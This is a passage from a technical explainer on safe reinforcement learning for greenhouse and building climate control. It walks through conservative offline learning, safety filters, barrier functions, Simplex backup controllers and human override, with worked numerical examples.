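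A copy is also unlikely to outperform the original. It is more useful as a starting point, as it was for the controller in the Indiana house. A project at Great Lakes Greenhouses used imitation too. To do better than the original, the controller has to learn which recorded actions led to good results.

### Why learning from records goes wrong

Offline reinforcement learning aims to build a first policy using only past records. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The algorithm uses these records to estimate a Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the return expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The policy then favours actions with high Q-values.

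A neural network can overestimate the return from actions that the records don't contain. Suppose the grower always heats when the air is at 18°C on a freezing night, and the true return from doing so is 10. The network might estimate a return of 14 for leaving the heating off, so the policy would leave it off. Offline training can't correct this error, because the policy never tries the action in a live greenhouse, where the resulting cooling would lower the estimate.

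The error also spreads to earlier steps, as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains. To estimate Q for one step, the algorithm adds the recorded reward to the discounted estimate for the next step. With a discount factor of 0.995, a false gain of 4 on a freezing night therefore makes the step before it look about 3.98 too good. A state 200 steps earlier still looks about 1.5 too good if the policy's path from it leads to that night, so an error in the estimate for midnight can distort decisions made the morning before.

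The two main ways to stop this are to hold the policy close to the recorded actions and to lower the estimates for actions that the records don't support. Ali and colleagues use a form of the first in their hotel controller, which they anchor to the building's existing behaviour each time it learns overnight.

### Conservative Q-learning

The best-known example of the second approach is conservative Q-learning. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-function by minimising

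$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat{\pi}_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the set of records, s′ is the next state, and $\hat{\pi}_\beta$ describes how often the baseline chose each action in the records.

The squared term on the right is the ordinary Q-learning loss. It penalises any gap between Q and the target y, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state.

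The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum Q-value over all possible actions, recorded or not, so minimising it lowers the estimate for whichever action currently looks best. The term after the minus sign is the average Q-value of the actions the baseline took, and minimising the whole expression raises those values. The two effects largely cancel when the best-looking action is also the usual one, but if the baseline never took that action, its estimate falls.

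Suppose that on the freezing night the network estimates a value of 10 for high heat, 10 for medium heat and 14 for no heat, and the grower used only the first two. The logarithm is 14.04 and the baseline average is 10, so the penalty is 4.04. If the network lowers its estimate for no heat to 10, the penalty drops to 1.10. No record supports the value of 14, so lowering it does not directly increase the squared term.

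The factor α sets the degree of caution. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, then with high probability the learned estimate of the policy's overall value does not exceed its true value. The method can still overrate individual actions, especially ones the baseline took often. The necessary α falls as records accumulate, but it also depends on how random the plant is, which the engineer seldom knows. In practice, someone has to tune α without being able to test the result on the plant.

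On many benchmark tasks, the method scored two to five times higher than earlier offline methods. It was also the only one to beat plain behaviour cloning on several realistic datasets recorded from people, so cloning is a strong baseline for this kind of data.

The caution grows quickly as the policy moves away from past practice. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) expresses the underestimate through the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how much two policies differ. The divergence is 1 for a policy that always takes an action the baseline took half the time, and 19 if the baseline took that action only 5% of the time. A rare action therefore needs a much larger advantage before the policy will adopt it.

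### Penalising disagreement between models

Another approach learns a model of the plant from the records and trains the policy inside it. To find out where the model is unreliable, engineers train several models, each on a different random part of the records. The models tend to agree where there are many records and to differ where they are guessing. The training reward then becomes

$$\tilde{r}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

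where u is the disagreement between the models' predictions and λ is the weight on caution.

For example, suppose a cooling plant can run at setting A or setting B, and four models predict its power use. For A they predict 98, 98, 102 and 102 kW, which gives an average of 100 and a spread (standard deviation) of 2. For B they predict 80, 80, 104 and 104 kW, an average of 92 and a spread of 12. Lower power is better, so the penalty is added to the prediction:

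| Penalty | Setting A | Setting B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 kW | 92 kW | B |
| Half a spread | 101 kW | 98 kW | B |
| One spread | 102 kW | 104 kW | A |

The choice changes at a weight of 0.8. The records can't be used to decide between 0.5 and 1, because the right weight depends on how bad a mistake would be. Half a spread seems ample if B's only risk is a higher electricity bill for an afternoon, but even one spread could be too little if B might leave a server room without enough cooling.

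One reason to penalise B, even though its average is lower, is that a policy compares many settings, and the one that looks best is often one whose prediction is too low. Suppose ten settings all truly use 100 kW, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a spread of 12 kW. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 82 kW on average, so a policy that ignored uncertainty would choose that setting for a saving of about 18 kW that doesn't exist.

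*Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* describes a policy trained on simulated experiences from several learned models. The training procedure discarded the most rewarding experiences to concentrate on bad outcomes. This prepares the policy for poor results in general, whereas a disagreement penalty steers it away from actions whose effects the models can't predict reliably.

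The two ideas are related. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that several families of cautious algorithms in effect plan for an unfavourable version of the plant that is consistent with the records.

Disagreement between models is an imperfect warning, because they can all make the same error. If every record comes from a greenhouse with a sticking vent, every model will learn the effects of that fault. After someone repairs the vent, the models' predictions will be wrong but still close together.

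### Changing the baseline only where there is enough data

Safe policy improvement starts from the baseline policy and changes it only where there is evidence for the change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a simple version that counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. It can choose freely among the other actions.

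Suppose the grower faced the same kind of cold night 1,000 times and chose high heat on 700 of them, medium heat on 250 and low heat on 50. With a threshold of 100, there are too few records of low heat, so the new policy keeps using it 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, it uses whichever of high and medium heat gave the better return. A variant may use a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline did. This variant has no formal guarantee, but it was even safer in the experiments.

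The guarantee for the main version has the form

$$\Pr\big[\rho(\pi)\ge\rho(\pi_b)-\zeta\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

where ρ is the expected return on the real plant, π is the new policy and π_b is the baseline. In words, the new policy will be at most ζ worse than the baseline, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The difficulty is the number of records this takes. Laroche and colleagues begin with an earlier result, which gives a sufficient count for every combination of state and action:

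$$N=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|X|\,|A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}$$

Here |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible return. One of the paper's test tasks has 25 states and 4 actions. For a toy problem of that size, with γ at 0.95, ζ at 10% of V_max and δ at 5%, the formula requires about 8.2 million records of each state-action combination. At one record every five minutes, collecting the records for a single combination would take 78 years.

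Their algorithm needs many records only for the combinations it changes, but its guarantee has the same form. *More for Less* (2023) points out that the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and derives lower thresholds for plants where each action can lead to only a few next states. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) also tries to use known structure in the problem to reduce the data needed. Engineers currently typically set the threshold by hand, according to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With a threshold of 100 in the toy problem, the guarantee would permit a loss larger than the whole range of possible returns.

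The method works much better than its guarantee suggests. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records for each test, and their algorithm beat the existing methods both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The sensible conclusion is that copying the baseline where records are scarce is good practice, but that the probability stated in the guarantee gives a plant owner almost no assurance.

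Two extensions make the method more practical. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows, so the policy can take more risks and still keep a guarantee. The original method also assumes that the engineer knows the baseline's exact probabilities, which no grower could supply. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates them from the records.

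### Learning beside a working controller

In the methods so far, training ends before the policy controls the plant. The learner can instead work alongside the baseline controller and take a growing share of control. Thorat and colleagues' vibration controller kept the conventional controller's contribution fixed, while Tian and colleagues reduced it as the learner improved.

*Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (2019) also uses a weighted average that shifts towards the learner, and deals with a problem that arises whenever the weights change. Suppose the baseline outputs a heating-pipe temperature of 50°C when 46°C would be best, and the learner has a weight of 20%. The learner has to output 30°C to bring the average down to 46°C. If its weight then rises to 50% and it still outputs 30°C, the pipes drop to 40°C. The paper's remedy is a second network that learns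 in advance how to act under the next weights and takes over when the weights change.

Switching between the controllers avoids this problem because the learner's actions are applied unchanged. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which either the baseline or the learner acts at each step. The learner acts if its estimated return beats the best estimate so far in that run by a set margin. Otherwise the choice is random, with odds that favour the baseline at first and shift to the learner during training, until the learner acts alone by the end.

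On simulated control tasks, this method's returns matched or exceeded those of its competitors. It also reached the goal more often than they did throughout training, even after the baseline was no longer used. The result depends on having a baseline that already reaches the goal reliably, if inefficiently. Bolychev and colleagues also state that the method does not enforce safety limits. An overconfident learner gets control exactly when it overrates its own action. It then receives data that reveal the error, which an offline learner can't do, but on a real plant this exposes the crop to the mistake.

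A third option, residual reinforcement learning, keeps the baseline permanently and adds a learned correction to the baseline's action. An engineer can cap the correction at, say, 2°C of pipe temperature, which directly limits how far the combined action can stray from existing practice. The drawback is that the plant continues to depend on the baseline.

### What caution costs

The performance lost to caution varies across recent studies, partly because they test different kinds of caution. In some cases the loss is close to zero. Manjavacas and colleagues tried letting their heating controller act up to 12 times an hour in simulation, found no substantial benefit over slower control, and settled on twice an hour to spare the heat pump's compressor. Bolychev and colleagues' method relied on the baseline early in training without reducing its final return.

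In other cases, caution doesn't help or does harm. On the least congested of the ten road networks, where the simulation gap was already small, Al Rafi and colleagues' best remedies brought no improvement and several settings got worse. Older results suggest that offline methods can lose more performance. In the 2021 paper on conservative Q-learning, the method did worse on two simulated walking robots as the share of random actions in the records rose, even though the records also contained expert actions. All these comparisons come from simulation, and none measures how much performance is lost to caution in a working greenhouse.

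According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the records cover well, and the limit on its loss depends on the uncertainty about the best option. In the cooling example, suppose each true value lies within one spread of its prediction. Setting A then uses at most 102 kW and B at least 80 kW, so choosing A wastes at most 22 kW. More records of B would lower that limit, but more records of a third, worse setting would not.

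That result is little comfort if the records barely cover anything except the baseline, and this is common. Suppose the greenhouse's rule sets the pipe temperature P from the air temperature T as P = 40 + 5(20 − T). An engineer wants to learn how both affect the change in air temperature over the next five minutes:

$$\Delta T=aP+bT+c$$

Because the rule fixes P whenever T is known, we can estimate only b − 5a from the records. If that equals −0.6, a could be 0.02, which means that hotter pipes warm the air, or −0.02, which means that they cool it. Ten more years of the same records would not settle which is true. The DeepMind and Trane cooling trials had the same problem with records from fixed rules. Safe policy improvement can't help here either, because when a rule always takes the same action in a given state, the records contain no alternative actions and the algorithm returns the rule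 unchanged.

Human operators vary their actions more, but often for reasons that nobody records. A grower may lower the humidity after noticing the first spots of mould. Low humidity then appears alongside diseased plants in the data, and a learner could conclude that dry air causes mould. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this problem as usual in observational data, where people's choices are often related to unrecorded causes of the outcome.

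A cautious policy also preserves the baseline's faults. If the grower has always ventilated too much at night, a cloned policy will do the same, and conservative Q-learning will favour it. A guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline is of little use when the baseline is poor. This is another reason to tune the existing rules first and collect the records from the tuned version.

Excessive caution is hard to notice, too. A policy that overrates an action will take it and, if still learning, correct the estimate from the result, but one that underrates an action avoids it and never collects the evidence to correct the estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts this as a consequence of pessimism, which avoids poorly recorded actions even if their true value is high. In the cooling example, a policy with a penalty of one spread would run setting A for years without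 learning that B used 92 kW.

A small amount of deliberate variation solves this problem. If the grower randomly raises or lowers the pipe temperature by 2°C on mild nights, T no longer fully determines P, and the grower can begin to learn from the records what heating does. Running setting B for an afternoon, with someone watching the temperatures, would probably be enough to find out whether that setting saves power.

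## Limits and backup controllers

A conservative policy can still propose a bad setting, especially in conditions that its records or simulator never covered. Engineers therefore put separate safeguards between the learned controller and the equipment, and design them to work whatever the controller proposes. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), these safeguards are meant to let the controller act freely only while the conditions that make it safe still hold, so nobody has to verify the whole neural network.

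### Fixed bounds and rate limits

The simplest safeguard is a fixed bound. If a grower allows pipe temperatures between 30°C and 60°C and the controller outputs 75°C, the software sends 60°C. A rate limit caps the change from one step to the next. At 2°C per five-minute step, a rise from 40°C to 60°C takes 50 minutes, which gives someone time to notice it.

Both are limits on actions, and software can guarantee them without predicting anything, as long as every command passes through the check and the equipment carries it out as given. Equipment doesn't always do that. Mulayim and colleagues report that in the Indiana house, the controller planned the heat pump's power draw, but the thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints. The engineers converted each plan into a setpoint, and the actual power sometimes differed significantly from the plan, so a cap on planned power would not have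 reliably capped actual power.

Fixed bounds also apply to only one setting and one step at a time, so they would let the vents stay closed throughout a hot afternoon. A rate limit can even prevent the controller from responding to an emergency in time. At 2°C per step, the pipes need 75 minutes to go from 30°C to 60°C, while the example greenhouse cools from 20°C to 10°C in about an hour without heating. On a freezing night, the grower should let the pipes warm quickly, even if the rate limit allows them to cool only slowly.

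Limits on future sensor readings are harder to keep. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) simulates an apartment whose heating had to stay within an energy budget whenever the grid operator asked. At each step, the filter divides the remaining energy by the remaining time to find a safe average power. If 12 kWh must last four hours, the average is 3 kW. If the heating uses 5 kWh in the first hour, the average for the other three drops to about 2.3 kW. The filter met every request, but the room temperature left its comfort range slightly more often than without it.

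### Correcting an action with a prediction

To keep a reading within its limit, software has to predict how each action will change it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, do this with a "safety layer", a short calculation that follows the policy. They first train a small network on past records to estimate the effect of each action:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a$$

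Here c(s) is the current reading, c(s′) is the next one, a is the list of actions, and g(s) is the change in the reading per unit of each action. The layer then looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal μ that keeps the predicted reading at or below the limit C. If only one limit is in play, the answer is

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g^{\top}\mu+c-C}{g^{\top}g}\right),\qquad a^{*}=\mu-\lambda g$$

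Suppose the air is at 24°C, the limit is 26°C and each unit of heating adds 0.5°C. The controller proposes 6 units, which would bring the air to 27°C. The layer calculates

$$\lambda=\frac{0.5\times 6+24-26}{0.5^2}=4,\qquad a^{*}=6-4\times 0.5=4$$

It sends 4 units, and the predicted temperature is exactly 26°C. If the controller had proposed 3 units, the prediction would have been 25.5°C, λ would have been zero, and the layer would have sent the 3 units unchanged.

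With several actions, the layer makes the largest cut to whichever action has the most effect per unit. Suppose the lamps also add 0.25°C per unit, and the controller proposes 6 units of heating and 4 of light, for a predicted 28°C. The layer cuts heating to 2.8 units and light to 2.4. The grower might prefer to cut only the heating, but the formula doesn't include the value of light to the crop.

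The correction works only if the estimated effects are right. If a unit of heating actually adds 0.7°C, the 4 units that the layer allows bring the air to 26.8°C. Delayed effects cause larger errors. Suppose each unit adds 0.5°C in this step and another 0.5°C in the next, as the pipes release their heat. The air reaches 26°C and then 28°C, even if the heating is off in the second step. To allow for such errors, Dalal and colleagues set the layer's limit below the real one. With a limit of 25°C, the layer allows 2 units, and the air rises to 25°C and then to 26°C.

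The formula also assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time, and that some action satisfies all the limits. In four simulated tasks of steering a ball or a spaceship inside walls, the layer prevented every violation in all ten training runs of each task. Penalising the controller for approaching the walls still allowed some violations at each of the six distances that Dalal and colleagues tried. However, Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the layer has no formal guarantee, because it learns its linear model from data.

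The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Dalal and colleagues collected theirs by taking random actions. When they held one random action for a whole run instead of changing it at every step, the network's predictions became more accurate, but the layer worked less well. The actions in ordinary plant records vary even less. In the earlier example of a greenhouse where a fixed rule set the pipe temperature, nobody could tell from the records whether hot pipes warm the air or cool it. A layer that learned the wrong direction would add heating when the greenhouse was already too hot.

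### Barrier functions and shields

The safety layer steps in only when the next reading would cross the limit. A control barrier function slows the approach earlier. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge, and requires every action to satisfy

$$h(s')\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(s)$$

where κ is between 0 and 1. In the heating example, h can be 26 minus the temperature, which is 2 at 24°C. With κ at 0.5, one step may use up at most half of the remaining margin, so the air may rise to 25°C and the controller gets 2 units of heating. The next step may take it to 25.5°C. With κ at 1, the rule is the same as the safety layer's.

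The guarantee requires an accurate model, or a known bound on its errors. It also requires that every state inside the limits has at least one available action that satisfies the inequality. Suppose the air is at 25.5°C, the sun will warm it by 1.5°C in the next step, and fully open vents can cool it by only 0.5°C. The air will reach 26.5°C whatever the controller does. The engineer must then define a smaller safe region that takes sunshine into account, so that the vents open earlier.

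To build a shield, an engineer simplifies the plant to a finite number of states, marks the unsafe ones, and then works backwards to mark every state from which no sequence of actions is sure to avoid them. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

Suppose that on a freezing night the air cools by 1°C in every step that the pipes are cold, and cold pipes take two steps to warm up. The air must not fall below 10°C. If the pipes are cold and the air is below 12°C, it is too late to save the crop, because the air will drop another 2°C before any heat arrives. The shield therefore has to forbid switching the heating off below 13°C. A shield that checked only the next reading would allow this at 11°C.

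The shield's guarantee holds if the simplified model includes everything the plant and the weather can do. Building such a model takes work, and *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) notes that calculating the shield can require a lot of computation.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, add a check on the model itself. They start with a computer-checked proof that certain actions are safe if the plant obeys a given set of equations. While the plant runs, a monitor compares each observed change with those equations. As long as the changes match, the learner can choose only from the actions proven safe. If a change doesn't match, the proof no longer applies, and the algorithm lets the learner take any action. That may be reasonable in a simulator, but a grower would want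 a backup controller to take over at that point.

Engineers can also prove that a particular trained policy stays within limits. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) does this for a home heating and cooling controller, using a bound on how sharply the network's output can change with its input. The policy passed with a margin of 2.003°C and cut comfort violations by 67% compared with hand-written rules. The paper's largest energy saving, 27.6%, came from a different policy. This kind of proof covers a fixed network, so engineers would have to repeat it after any further training.

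### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture applies a learned controller's actions unchanged until they become dangerous, then switches the whole plant to a backup. It has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Flight control and spacecraft engineers have since adopted it (*GURU*, 2026).

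The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Phan and colleagues call the states from which it can do so the recoverable region, and illustrate it with a small rover whose backup simply brakes. The braking distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}$$

where v is the speed and $a_{\max}$ the strongest braking. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with braking of 1.6 metres per second squared, it needs 0.2 metres to stop. With another 0.21 metres of safety margin, the backup has to take over at least 0.41 metres from an obstacle. At half the speed, braking takes only 0.05 metres, and 0.26 metres is enough.

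A greenhouse has something like a braking distance too. Suppose it is −5°C outside, the limit is 10°C, the monitor checks every five minutes, and the pipes take ten minutes to warm up after the backup turns them on. If the heating fails just after a check, no heat arrives for 15 minutes. Rearranging the earlier cooling formula gives the switching temperature:

$$T_{\text{switch}}=T_{\text{out}}+(T_{\text{limit}}-T_{\text{out}})\,e^{d/\tau}$$

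Here d is the delay, and τ is again two hours with the vents shut and half an hour with them open.

| Vents | Backup must take over at |
|---|---|
| Shut | 12.0°C |
| Open, and the backup shuts them at once | 14.3°C |
| Open, and the backup leaves them open | 19.7°C |

A monitor set to 11°C would trigger the backup too late even with the vents shut. The air could be just above 11°C at one check and, with the backup working correctly, still fall to about 9.1°C before the pipes warmed up.

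The table also shows the value of a capable backup. A backup that can't shut the vents has to take over almost as soon as the greenhouse drops below its usual 20°C. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give mobile robots several backup controllers and choose among them to suit the situation, which widens the range in which the learned controller can operate.

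A monitor that forecasts further ahead can still switch to the backup too late. Miller and colleagues show that this can happen if the monitor only checks whether the learned controller will stay within limits during the forecast. For example, at the end of a ten-minute forecast, the air may still be above 10°C but cooling too fast for the backup to keep it there. The monitor should instead check whether the backup could recover after the learned controller's next action.

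*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) uses a test of this kind. Its filter simulates the proposed action followed by a series of backup actions, and allows the proposal only if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe. In two simulated driving tasks, where a stationary car is safe, the filter allowed no violations during training. A greenhouse can't be made safe by stopping all its equipment, because it keeps losing heat. Its safe state would have to be one that the backup controller can hold all night, which requires fuel and a working boiler.

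For Simplex to guarantee safety, the backup must keep the system safe from any state in its recoverable region, the monitor must receive accurate readings, and the switch must work even if the learned controller's computer has crashed. The backup should also not share the learned controller's faults. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault that affects every identical copy, and the usual defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise argues that plain duplication doesn't protect against faults that the copies share. An ordinary thermostat with its own thermometer would therefore be a much better backup than a second copy of the same neural network.

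### When the model is wrong

All the mechanisms that protect a sensor reading depend on a model of the plant, and the model will sometimes be wrong. Recent filters are designed to detect these errors and adapt.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compare each of the model's predictions with the later sensor reading. If the model predicted 19.0°C and the greenhouse is at 18.4°C, the error is 0.6°C. Their filter uses recent errors to set a margin around the next prediction, looks for the most dangerous state within that margin, and switches to a safe policy if that state is too risky. When the model predicts well, the margin shrinks and the filter rarely intervenes.

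Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. Two other adaptive filters failed to respond in time, and the car crashed. One of them relied on disagreement between several models, but the models' predictions remained similar even though they were all wrong. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the growing prediction error and steered the car away.

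The researchers also tested the filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the filters received outdated camera images, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing throws as theirs did.

In the simulated arm tests, the margin was meant to cover 80% of errors. An error larger than the margin raised this coverage target by four percentage points, and a smaller one lowered it by one point. Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often errors exceed the margin, but with these settings the bound still allows it in roughly 30% of steps over a long run. They state that the method reacts to errors after they occur and does not formally guarantee safety. In a greenhouse with one reading every five minutes, a few errors larger than the margin could take up most of the time available for a rescue.

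*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retrains its model on new data each round instead of only widening the margin. It then trains a new filter inside that model until the filter passes a test, and only then trains the controller with the filter in place. Retraining can correct the model for a lasting change, such as a boiler that has lost efficiency. But a bad batch of data could weaken the new filter, so the filter needs its own checks.

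*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses an adaptive backup controller. A learned controller, called the student, runs the plant until the plant leaves an inner safe region. The backup, called the teacher and based on physical equations, then takes over, brings the plant back, and passes on its experience for the student to learn from. The inner region is smaller than the true safe region to leave time for sensing, computing and moving the actuators. Each time the teacher takes over, it recalculates its control rule from the latest sensor data, so it doesn't rely on a single model of the whole plant.

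On a real four-legged robot, the student (the learned controller) learned to walk safely without the teacher (the backup) in 20 runs of 15 seconds, after training in a simulator. In a simulated landscape with ice and uneven ground, the robot fell when using one older backup design and crashed when using another. The teacher alone finished the course in 55.5 seconds. Adding the student cut the time to 45.3 seconds and reduced energy use by 19%.

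The teacher's guarantee holds only if the gap between its equations and the real plant stays within a known bound. Mao and colleagues add a mechanism that estimates the gap and compensates when it grows too large. This should help with changes that show up in the measurements, but a sensor fault is harder to handle because the measurements are wrong.

If a thermometer sticks at 20°C while the greenhouse cools, a safety layer, a barrier function and a Simplex monitor will all permit the wrong actions. A fixed bound will still hold, because it doesn't use the reading. The practical defences are a second thermometer of another type and an alarm for readings that don't change. The monitor should also switch to the backup when a reading is missing or implausible. The backup needs at least one mode that works without the suspect sensor, such as running the pipes at a fixed moderate temperature.

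### Limits that conflict or are missing

Sometimes no action satisfies every limit. On a damp, freezing night, the greenhouse may need its vents open to keep humidity below 85% and closed to keep the air above 10°C. The safety layer's formula has no valid answer in that case, and Fulton and Platzer's algorithm assumes that the set of allowed actions is never empty. Conflicts become more likely as the number of limits grows, and the DeepMind and Trane cooling trials had 83 constraints.

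The owner should therefore rank the limits before deployment. In the greenhouse, the 10°C minimum should rank above the humidity limit, because cold can ruin the crop in an hour, while mould takes days. The software can then relax the less important limit just enough to make an action possible, and alert the grower. Without a ranking, the outcome depends on what the code does when the calculation fails, which may be to send the controller's original action unchanged.

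A filter also can't enforce limits that operators take for granted and never write down. If a grower never specified how often the boiler can start, for example, a learned controller could switch it on and off every five minutes for a small saving.

A cautious temporary limit is the range of past operation, including rates of change and the number of starts per day, widened only after someone has considered the consequences. This won't catch unusual combinations of individually normal settings. It also helps to ask the operator what they would be alarmed to see on the screen.

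### Abrupt switches and dependence on the filter

Switching controllers can cause problems even when both work properly. If the pipes are at 35°C and the backup suddenly sets a target of 60°C, the change may strain the boiler. A PID backup can also accumulate a large error while another controller runs the plant, so its first command may be extreme. Engineers avoid this by continually resetting the backup so that its output would start from the current setting. Tian and colleagues avoid sharp switches by using a weighted average of two controllers, but a backup with 15 minutes to save a crop has to take over quickly, so a gradual transfer needs to start earlier.

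Control may also switch back and forth if the backup warms the greenhouse just past the switching point and hands over to the learned controller, which immediately cools it again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control only when the system is safe and stable. At top speed, Phan and colleagues' rover switches to its backup 0.41 metres from an obstacle. It switches back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The greenhouse could similarly switch to its backup at 12°C and return control at 15°C. In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in charge until a person re-enabled the other controller, which is probably wiser for the first weeks of operation.

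A learned controller can also come to depend on its filter. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum while a filter replaced every unsafe action with the backup's action. The controllers learned from the replacements. They then tested each trained controller without the filter from 1,000 random starting positions. With both learning algorithms they tried, all 1,000 runs ended in an unsafe action. When they instead trained the controllers on their own unsafe proposals, with a large penalty for each, none of the runs ended in an unsafe action.

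This is probably because the first group never received data about their bad proposals. Such a controller may appear to work very well because the filter corrects its mistakes. If someone loosens the filter or moves the controller to another greenhouse, its behaviour could change completely. The operator should log every correction and treat a rise in their number as a fault, even if all the readings stay within limits.

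Training with penalties can reduce how often the backup intervenes. In another of Phan and colleagues' simulations, a deliberately undertrained controller delivered insulin to diabetes patients. The backup intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs, and the controller retrained each time. The backup did not intervene in any of the remaining 9,600 runs.

### Whether filters are too cautious

A common complaint is that these safeguards block so many safe actions that the learned controller loses its advantage, and there is good evidence for this. Miller and colleagues give a simple example in which the standard recoverable-region rule never lets the learned controller act, even though that controller would have been safe throughout. In their simulations of vehicles and aircraft, a switching rule trained by reinforcement learning often increased the use of the untrusted controller by more than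 50%, but it did worse than a standard method in two of the more complex scenarios.

Filters that work from camera images have the same problem. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tested several on a simulated task in which a planner had to reach a goal without touching obstacles. Two of the designs blocked so many safe actions that the planner failed to reach most goals. A third, which used a separate network to pick out safety information, let the planner reach as many goals as it did with no filter and prevented most contacts. But runs with this filter ended in contact with a wall more often than runs with the other filters. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm tests, a rival filter had the fewest failures when conditions changed, partly because it often made the robot stall.

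Oh and colleagues argue that caution need not reduce performance. They prove that a learner trained and deployed with a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as the best policy that never breaks a limit. A perfect filter blocks an action only if that action would make a later failure possible. The proof also assumes that the plant's behaviour doesn't change and that training starts from a safe state. In their driving simulations, the filtered controllers matched or exceeded the unfiltered ones, and in one task the rollout filter sped up learning because the car spent less time on crashes.

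The theorem shows that a perfect filter need not reduce performance, but few controlled systems can have one. The exact calculation becomes impractical above six continuous state variables, according to Oh and colleagues, and van Laatum and colleagues' tomato model has 27. The neural networks used instead let some violations through. Engineers can compensate with a wider safety margin, but this makes the filter somewhat more cautious.

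How much the safety filter restricts the learned controller depends on how close the plant normally runs to the point where the backup takes over. With the vents closed, the example greenhouse's backup takes over at 12°C, well below the 16.5°C at which a typical set of rules turns on the heating at night. The filter would hardly ever interfere, and the grower would gain little from a more permissive one. If the backup couldn't close the vents, it would take over at 19.7°C and interfere almost every cold night. In that case, fitting a motor that lets the backup close the vents would give the learned controller more freedom than a better filter algorithm would.

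## Human override and its weak points

A backup controller handles faults that its designers foresaw. A person can also notice things that no sensor measures, such as wilting leaves or a smell of burning, and can decide that the controller's goal is wrong. Human override lets that person block, replace or stop the controller's actions, and some laws require owners to provide it. The override helps only if someone notices the problem in time and still knows how to run the plant.

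### Four kinds of override

The kinds of override differ mainly in what happens when nobody does anything.

If each action needs approval, the plant keeps its old settings until a person agrees to the change. This suits rare decisions with large, slow effects, such as lowering the night temperature for the next month, but not routine control. The example greenhouse would produce 288 requests a day, spread across day and night, which would take 2.4 hours to review at 30 seconds each. Google's operators found advisory mode, which works this way, too laborious. A grower facing that many requests will probably start approving them without reading them.

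With a veto, the action goes ahead unless someone blocks it within a set time. This takes much less work, but silence counts as consent even when the grower is asleep. A veto works best for plans made well ahead. For example, the software could post its heating plan for the night at 17:00 and give the grower until 18:00 to change it.

In a takeover, the person sets the pipes and vents directly, and the controller's commands no longer reach the equipment. A takeover suits problems that last for hours or days, such as a storm-damaged vent or a new variety that the controller has no data on. The person needs to understand the plant and may need someone to take the next shift.

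An emergency stop is for dangers that leave no time for diagnosis, such as a vent closing on a worker's arm. In a greenhouse, a single button that cut all power would be dangerous on a freezing night, because it would also stop the heating. The owner therefore needs two controls, one that cuts power to a dangerous machine and another that disconnects the learned controller and starts the backup.

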